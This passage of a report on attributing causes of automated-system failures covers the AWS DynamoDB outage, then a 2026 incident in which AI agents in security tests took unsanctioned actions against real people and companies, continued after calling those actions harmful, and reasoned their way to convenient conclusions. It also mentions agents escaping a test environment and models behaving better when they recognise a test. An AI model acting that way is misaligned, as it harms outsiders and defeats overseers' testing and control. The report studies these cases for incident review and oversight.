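Computing services can fail in cascades, as power grids do, but they can also stay down after the original problem is gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. A trigger overloads a service, the programs that use it resend their unanswered requests, and these retries keep it overloaded.

Suppose a server handles up to 100 requests a second, in order of arrival, and normally receives 60. A program that gets no reply within a second resends its request, up to twice, and ignores late replies. The server then freezes for two seconds. When it resumes, 120 original requests and 60 retries are waiting. Every reply now comes too late, so the programs send each request three times. The server then receives 180 requests a second, and the queue grows by 80 a second even though the freeze is over.

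If the freeze had lasted only half a second, every reply would have arrived in time and the queue would have cleared by itself. With the same 60 new requests a second, the server can therefore run normally or stay stuck, depending on what happened earlier. Engineers can free it by emptying the queue, or by accepting no more than 33 new requests a second until the queue is short again.

The freeze and the retries are both but-for causes of the outage. Without retries, the server would have caught up three seconds after the freeze. Engineers often test a suspected cause by removing it and watching for an improvement. Here that test would wrongly rule out the freeze, because the freeze started the outage but did not keep it going.

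AI agents that resend failed calls can become part of such a loop. In the example, the queue would begin to shrink only if more than two-thirds of the programs stopped retrying, so no single program's retries pass the but-for test.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, the northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had problems for more than 14 hours. AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is detailed enough to separate the trigger from the hidden fault and from the feedback loops that prolonged the failure.

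Programs find a service's network address in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS). At AWS, a program called the Planner regularly writes new lists of addresses for the database service DynamoDB, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, install them. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but did not check again. Meanwhile, a second Enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then replaced the new list with its old one, and the second Enactor deleted that list because it was out of date. This left the service's main address record empty, and the automation could not repair it.

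Each Enactor followed its rules. The replacement and the deletion both pass the but-for test, because the record would not have become empty if either had not happened.

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but many of the leases that AWS uses to manage its physical servers had expired during the database failure. The management system holds a lease on each server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Virtual servers that were already running continued to work, but customers could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When the database came back, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued the work again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the description of a metastable failure.

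A second loop began around 5:30 a.m. in the equipment that distributes traffic among servers. Automatic health checks failed on new servers whose network settings had not arrived yet, so the system took working equipment out of service and put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching increased the load on the health-check system and slowed it, which led to further removals.

| Part of the failure | What happened | Remedy |
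|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One Enactor was unusually slow | |
| Hidden fault | Enactors checked a list's age only once, and could delete a list in use | AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the fault |
| Lease loop | Renewals timed out and returned to the queue | Engineers limited new work and restarted machines at 4:14 a.m.; AWS is adding tests of this kind of recovery |
| Health-check loop | Failed checks removed working equipment and overloaded the checking system | Engineers disabled the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m.; AWS is limiting how much capacity they can remove |

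AWS names the hidden fault as the root cause. This explains why the outage began, but 82% of its duration came after engineers had restored the addresses. For part of that time, systems were working through ordinary backlogs, but the lease system made no progress for almost two hours. The lease loop therefore explains more than the Enactors do about why a company could not start servers at four in the morning.

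AWS also does not explain why the first Enactor was slow. It credits the restarts with clearing the lease queues, but engineers limited incoming work at the same time, so the recovery does not show whether either measure alone would have been enough. AWS has an interest in presenting the event favorably, though it admits that its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from the lease failure.

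### Unsanctioned actions during a security test

The Enactors followed fixed rules, so engineers could trace the failure to a missing check. The rules of an AI agent built on a language model are much harder to inspect, so a reviewer has to infer from its behavior why it chose an action.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to attribute outcomes to single actions of AI agents after an incident in July 2026. The incident happened while AISI was testing seven models on security exercises in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting harm.

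AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents access to the open internet and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous uses of the models. In some runs, faulty instructions also ruled out the intended solution. AISI did not specifically tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them respect such limits.

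Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. If both models were equally likely to act this way and all runs were independent, a gap this large would appear about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and other material that later agents found and used. This interference makes the counts weaker evidence about the models.

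### Resuming from an edited summary

AISI then investigated the most serious run. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary to fit within the model's context window. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used these summaries to test which information would have changed what the agent did.

The researchers took the summary from just before a key action and edited it to indicate that the people concerned were real and had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment with no internet access, where another model generated the responses to its commands. The researchers ran 25 of these continuations with no edits and 25 for each even number of edits from 2 to 16. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions, such as whether continuing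 would harm a real person.

With 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit prohibition, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The 95% confidence intervals are 86% to 100% without the prohibition and about 3% to 31% with it, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The answers to the direct questions changed much sooner. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would be harmful and outside the scope of the test, but it still continued whenever it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued when their own answers described the action as harmful. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. A question about harm also draws a model's attention to harm,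 which the task itself may not do, so the answers do not show what the model considered while working.

Järviniemi and colleagues see signs of what they call motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on whatever conclusion allows it to continue. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the person was real, and all of them supported the view that the person was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the person was real and arguments for the false conclusion were bound to be the faulty ones. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models, and used them more as its attack proceeded. Another model judged that the new evidence over that period pointed against a connection between the person and the test in 18 of 25 runs, and toward a connection in only one.

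As a replay, the experiment is much less exact than restoring a saved state. Several features affect how to read its results:

- The researchers had already corrected misleading wording in the summary, such as descriptions of real people as simulated. Even the version with no numbered edits was therefore not a true placebo continuation of the original run.
- The edited summary still listed further steps of the plan. The experiment thus measures whether Mythos 5 abandons a plan already under way, and it might have been less willing to begin one.
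- "Continued" includes preparing for a harmful action as well as attempting or completing one.
- The prohibition was part of the summary. The same words in the original instructions might have worked better or worse.

The simulated responses create another problem, because a model that notices they are simulated can reasonably conclude that nobody will be harmed. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9% of its simulated continuations of the incident. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their main analysis of the incident because it noticed the simulation too often. In a larger test, GPT-6 Astra described the responses as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of runs.

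### Why newer models behaved better

That larger test used 100 invented scenarios to measure how common this conduct is. The table shows how often each model attempted the most serious kind of action, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted the action | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
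| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, so it might act in an easier situation despite its zero here. The zero for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model filled its context window before the test was over in 153 of its 200 runs.

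All the Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on both investigations, reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

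As a rough check on AISI's explanation, suppose a newer model never attempts the action when it recognizes the test and otherwise behaves like Mythos 5. It would have to recognize the test in about 98% of runs to lower the rate from 60% to 1%, and in more than 99% to lower it to 0.3%. That is possible, because a model can recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning. If it recognized the test less often, something else must have improved as well.

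Anthropic has some direct evidence for the effect of training, although it comes from other incidents. In September 2026, it published an analysis of four cases in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning in a test not used in training. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of successive models, which differ in many ways. But the test measured reasoning rather than harmful actions, and the extra training might also have made models better at recognizing tests.

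Anthropic's figures for the newer models are also less reassuring than AISI's. In a simulation based on one of the four cases, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. In every such run, the newer models first correctly stated that they were in a simulation. Their improvement therefore depends heavily on the scenario, and neither set of figures is a basis for predicting how they would behave in a real network.

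cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how recognizing a test changes its models' behavior. The post cites Anthropic's audits, in which treating the situation as a test influenced a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These shares are far below 98%, but the audits used different scenarios and cannot settle the matter. A better experiment would take models with and without the additional training, give both the same task, and vary only the clues that reveal a test.

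### The model, the instructions and the environment

The environment is the easiest of the three to assess, because none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone without a route to the open internet, whichever model was running and whatever its instructions. AISI had chosen to allow access, and it admits that it was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. Its monitoring was not designed to work in real time, so nothing intervened during the actions. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the models in it misbehave.

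The instructions contributed in two ways. Some wrongly prohibited the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried it anyway in 7 of 10 runs with this fault. However, disobeying an instruction that makes a task impossible is different from acting against outsiders, and these ten runs are not the ten with unsanctioned actions. AISI also found that agents sometimes took unsanctioned actions when they had all the instructions they needed, so the fault was not necessary. The lack of an explicit prohibition probably mattered more, since adding one in the simulated continuations prevented further action in 22 of 25 cases.

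Given the same edited summaries as Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 never continued, so the incident depended on the model as well as on its surroundings. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 behaved as it did because its training rewarded convenient conclusions that helped it finish tasks, but they lacked the training data to test this. Anthropic, which has the data, looked for the origin of similar reasoning in its own incidents and found no single root cause.

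A model's written reasoning during an incident is weak evidence of what it believed. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew this interpretation after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record. Clearer signs that the environment was real hardly changed the model's actions until those signs became unambiguous. By August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents, including AISI's, to a failure of operational security together with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

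These causes can't be assigned shares of the incident that add up to 100%, because closing the internet connection would have prevented all of the harm the actions risked, and a model like Opus 5.5 might have avoided all of it too. The effect of the instructions also depends on the model. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it took to be part of its exercise. When researchers reran parts of that incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In AISI's continuations, similar clues made no difference to Mythos 5, and only the outright prohibition did.

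## Writing the review and setting oversight

An incident review has to cover what happened, what probably caused it and what should change. Careful tests are of little use if the review overstates their results.

### A procedure for the review

Suppose a maintenance agent restarts a shop's database server at 2:02 p.m. to install a security update. Eight minutes later, the shop's payments stop for 47 minutes. A review of this outage could have six steps.

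1. Preserve the evidence before repairing anything. This includes the state of the system, the exact input to every step, the version and settings of every agent and model, and the random seeds with the position reached in each sequence. If engineers have to restart something at once, they should note what the restart erased.
2. State the question and the comparison before studying the record. "Did the restart cause the outage?" could become "Would payments have failed that afternoon if the agent had postponed the restart until night?"
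3. List the contributing factors, meaning the conditions that helped produce the outcome without being its sole cause. Conditions that nobody changed that day belong on the list too.
4. Test the factors that allow it, with the number of runs fixed in advance, and mark the others as untested.
5. Report the size of each effect with its uncertainty, including the tests that found nothing.
6. Where the evidence does not settle the question, write "not determinable" and give the reason.

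What to do next depends on why the range is wide. If records are missing, the company can log more in future. If there were too few replays, the reviewers can run more. But if the answer depends on how chance would have affected an action the agent never took, even unlimited replays may leave the range wide, and the company should stop running them.

### One finding written two ways

An overclaimed finding about the outage might read:

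> The outage happened because the agent restarted an overloaded server. If it had waited until night, payments would have continued normally. It should have seen that the server was too busy.

A defensible version is longer:

> The agent restarted the server at 2:02 p.m., and payments failed from 2:10 to 2:57. In a copy of the system restored to 2:01, payments failed in 75 of 100 runs with the restart and in 30 of 100 with the restart postponed, a difference of 45 percentage points (95% interval 32 to 56). When the restart went ahead but the payment programs made fewer automatic retries, payments failed in 12 of 100 runs. Both the restart and the retry settings contributed. The probability that postponing the restart would have prevented this outage is between 40% and 100%, so we cannot determine whether it would have. We could not test the effect of that day's heavy traffic, and the copy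 does not include how customers reacted to delays. The agent's instructions allowed restarts below 70% load. Its display showed 60%, but that reading was nine minutes old and the true load was 85%.

The short version presents a higher chance of failure as a certainty, although payments also failed in 30 of the runs without the restart. It leaves out the retries, which made a larger difference in the tests. It also makes the agent seem at fault for missing something that its display did not show.

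The range of 40% to 100% comes from the limits for a single run given earlier. If the failure rates were exactly 75% and 30%, those limits would be 60% and 93%, but sampling error widens them. The finding does not divide the outage into percentage shares for the restart and the retries, because their effects overlap. The two effects add up to 108 percentage points, although the failure rate could fall by at most 75.

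### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Those who did not learn the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Groups that read of a different ending found that ending more probable. The bias remained when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

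Outcome bias can occur even when everyone agrees on the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a physician chose to perform a heart operation on a man. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The physician had the same information in both versions of the case, but the man survived in one and died in the other. The students rated such decisions as better when they turned out well, although they generally believed that outcomes should not count.

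There is a good argument for that belief. An agent has to choose before it knows the outcome, so any policy must treat two situations alike if they look identical to the agent. A reviewer who approves the restart when payments survive and condemns it when they fail therefore applies a standard that no policy could meet. A standard that an agent can meet must depend only on the information the agent had when it decided.

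Under such a standard, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost given that information. Suppose that at 60% load a restart has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000, while postponing the update leaves a 5% chance of a break-in that costs the same. The expected cost is $2,000 for restarting and $5,000 for waiting, so restarting is the better decision even though it sometimes causes an outage.

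The 75% failure rate from the replays cannot replace the 2% in this calculation. The replays started from the true load of 85%, which the agent did not know, so they measure the effect of the restart rather than whether it was a sensible decision.

What the agent could easily have found out is still relevant to the review. If the agent could have gotten a live reading within a second, relying on the old one on the display was also a decision, and the reviewer can ask whether the agent had reason to doubt it.

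Outcomes are also useful evidence when the record does not show what the agent knew. Suppose half of all restarts are careless, with a 20% chance of an outage, and half are careful, with a 2% chance. An outage then raises the probability that the restart was careless from 50% to 91%. If the log shows that the agent made every reasonable check, the outage is no further evidence of carelessness. A long series of outcomes can also show that the risk estimates were wrong, for example if 10 of 50 restarts with an estimated 2% risk end in outages.

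To limit both biases, a company can give one reviewer the record only up to the decision and ask how likely each possible outcome was. It can also ask reviewers to explain how events could have turned out differently. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that this reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it.

### Root causes and systems

Root-cause analysis traces a failure back to a cause that, if corrected, would prevent a repeat. A common method is to keep asking why. The payments stopped because the server restarted under heavy load. It restarted because the agent's display showed 60%. The display was wrong because it updated only every ten minutes, and it updated so rarely because somebody wanted to save computing time. The company can then fix the display.

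This is quick and works well when one part has a clear defect, like the missing age check in AWS's Enactors. But the answer depends on where the questions start and stop. An investigator who begins by asking why the trouble lasted 47 minutes will identify the retries as the cause and never look at the display.

In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, rejected the search for a root cause. He argued that complex systems always contain many small faults and keep running because people and backup systems compensate for them. A disaster happens when several faults combine, none of which would have caused it alone. In his view, people single one out because they want something specific to blame, not because they understand the failure.

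In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every component works as designed. An investigator using her method draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The investigator then finds out which of each controller's commands were missing, wrong or badly timed, and why the controller's choices seemed right at the time.

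In the example, the agent relied on out-of-date load readings. The operations team controlled the agent through the 70% rule but received no reports on how old the readings were. Nobody controlled the total number of retries, because each payment program belonged to a different team. The five-minute version of root-cause analysis would have missed the last two problems.

A systems analysis takes much longer, has no natural stopping point and does not measure how much each factor mattered. Its results also depend on who draws the diagram. A review can use a systems analysis to list the factors, and replays or simulations to measure the factors that can be tested that way. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout worked roughly this way.

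### When everyone can point to someone else

One objection to long lists of factors is that they let everyone escape blame. If ten parties each contributed one factor, each can blame the other nine. A company that reviews its own agents has a particular reason to prefer a long list to a short one that includes its managers.

People can be responsible for harm without proof that a single action caused it, because they chose the agent's policy, set its limits and decided to deploy it, and those choices affect how often harm occurs. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 restarts a year without a live load check, and 20 of those restarts cause outages. If tests show that the check would reduce this to 4, the company is answerable for about 16 additional outages a year, even though nobody can identify which 16.

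If the check never causes an outage itself, each of the 20 outages has, on average, an 80% chance of being one the check would have prevented. A contract with customers could require the company to pay 80% of every loss. Courts have traditionally awarded full damages or none, so such a rule is easier to agree on in advance than to win in a lawsuit.

The reply depends on the company having reliable rates for both policies, and the decision to deploy has to be judged on what people knew when they made it. The model's developer, the company that deploys it and the people who wrote its instructions can still disagree about whose decision it was.

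That dispute is easier to avoid if the roles are written down beforehand. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how the EU's voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models divides responsibility for managing large-scale risks. Providers assign four responsibilities: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring that the management works. A company that uses agents could likewise record who chose the model, who set each limit and who approved the deployment.

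### What reporting laws require

A law that requires companies to report AI incidents has to define how closely the AI must be connected to the harm, and the report is usually due long before anyone has finished investigating.

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

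The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the causal link with a but-for test. A malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a medical scan and a physician then chooses the wrong treatment. The provider must report within 10 days after a death and within 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because that is too short for most investigations, the provider may send an incomplete report first.

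The Act also supports the first step of the procedure. Until it has told the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, new settings and edited log files as examples of such changes. For systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Office order a company to keep data and documents.

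Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The 2026 regulation does not postpone Article 73 by name, but it postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for the start of the reporting duty and still lists the guidance as a draft.

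Even then, the duty will miss many of the cases discussed here. Trading shares is not on the list of high-risk uses. For most critical infrastructure, the European Commission limits reports under Article 73 to violations of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already require companies to report disruptions. One of these, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. Staged deadlines suit attribution better than a single one, although the Iberian panel needed almost 11 months.

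Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, notes that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists what they must report about an incident: the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of this requires an analysis of causes. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, though the state will start publishing its own report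 on the incidents in 2027.

Few events qualify for mandatory reporting under SB 53. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report the break-in. They also object that a company often cannot know whether an incident meets the law's conditions without the information that reporting is supposed to produce. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the same incident reportable under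 EU law but warn that future ones may not be.

### How the legal tests treat joint causes

The EU's test works well when several causes were all necessary, because each of them passes. The result is less clear when one cause would have been enough without another. In the example of the three sellers, only A's sale passes if the harm is "the price collapsed". If the harm in its concrete form includes the exact time and depth of the fall, B's and C's sales may pass too, since the price would have fallen later or less far without them. But if the harm is described in great detail, almost any action passes. In a chaotic system, even a trivial message would pass, because it changes the exact time of a later outage. The draft does not specify how much detail to include.

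Under SB 53, by contrast, harm that a model causes in combination with other software does not count as a catastrophic risk if the model "did not materially contribute", according to an analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly. A contribution can be material without being necessary, so B and C could both qualify, but people can disagree about what is material. According to the same analysis, a loss in share value does not count as property damage, so a market crash would probably fall outside the law anyway.

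A third option is to leave causation out of the reporting rule. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires the companies named in its order to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before, whether or not the system caused the crash.

| Rule | Connection that triggers a report | Treatment of joint causes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with draft guidance | The harm would not, or probably not, have occurred without the malfunction | Clear if every cause was necessary, doubtful if one was superfluous |
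| California SB 53, harm involving other software | The model contributed materially | A cause can count without being necessary |
| NHTSA's crash order | The system was in use shortly before | All count |

The NHTSA rule requires reports of many crashes that the driving system did not cause, and someone has to sort them. But companies cannot withhold a report by disputing the cause, and the regulator can compare crash rates across many cases. For AI agents, an equivalent rule might require a report whenever an agent acted on a system in the hour before a serious failure. An hour would be too short for slow effects like those of the shop's over-order.

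### Oversight that does not wait for attribution

As in share trading, many protective measures work whatever the cause turns out to be. The simplest is a cap on the size and speed of the agent's actions. If an agent may place 20 orders an hour of up to $1,000 each, and somebody reviews its orders every two hours, it can commit at most $40,000 between reviews. The cap has to apply to the running total as well, or the agent can split a large order into small ones. A capped agent will sometimes act too slowly or place orders too small to be useful, such as when it needs to sell quickly in an emergency.

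Caps on single agents do not limit what many agents do together. Suppose 200 trading agents each hold a position with a standard deviation of $10,000. If they act independently, their total has a standard deviation of about $141,000. If their positions have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to $1.42 million, ten times as much, although each agent's position varies no more than before. To limit this, a company can set a joint cap, add random delays or use different models. Different models cost more to maintain, and some will be worse than the best one. When the agents belong to competing companies, a joint cap also requires an exchange or regulator that can see all their positions.

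Reversible steps give people time to find a mistake. An agent can schedule a payment to leave the account an hour later, or archive a file instead of deleting it. This takes time and storage, and customers may not accept the wait. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Undoing an action can also disturb a feedback loop again, as the operators in Spain found when their steps to calm the oscillations raised the voltage.

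A staged rollout gives a new agent or version to a small share of users first. If the company chooses those users at random, it can also compare them fairly with everyone else. Where users share one market, it can use a switchback experiment instead. Staging delays the benefits for most users and gives some a worse service. Small stages also miss rare failures. After 300 runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Small stages also miss effects that appear only at scale, because an agent that manages 1% of orders may hardly move the price.

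Finally, a company can monitor total outcomes, such as profit, failed payments or voltage, and stop or restrict its agents when a total leaves its normal range. Circuit breakers in share trading work this way. In the shop example at the start of this report, an alarm on the first losing week could have reset all later orders to 100 units. The over-order would have cost $700 instead of $2,800, even if nobody had found the slip. The main drawback is false alarms. An hourly check with a 1% false alarm rate interrupts the business about 88 times a year. A 0.1% rate reduces this to about nine, but the alarm reacts later to real trouble. Stopping an agent can also do damage, so the company needs a tested way to carry on without it.

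### When to approve individual actions

Having a person approve every action takes a lot of labor, though it seems safer than any of these measures. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each check takes two minutes, the checks take more than 33 hours a day, or the work of over four people. Tired reviewers may also approve almost everything.

Approval pays for itself when

chance that the action is harmful × chance that the reviewer notices × loss > cost of the check

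Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer notices half of these, and each check costs $2. Review is then worth its cost only if a harmful action could lose more than $4,000. The threshold is higher if reviewers also reject good actions or if the delay causes losses.

Approval therefore makes most sense when there is time for review and the action is one of a few that are large and hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or switching a major power line. It works better if the reviewer has information that the agent lacks. A reviewer looking at the same outdated display would not have stopped the restart, but a colleague who knew that a sale had just begun might have.

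An AI supervisor costs less per check, but in the experiments by Canale and Soulis, GPT-6.1 Sol repaired fewer failures when it had to intervene live than when it diagnosed them afterwards. When harm comes from many ordinary actions together, neither a person nor a model can stop it by checking each action separately. With the 200 solar plants, for example, each request to switch off would look harmless on its own.
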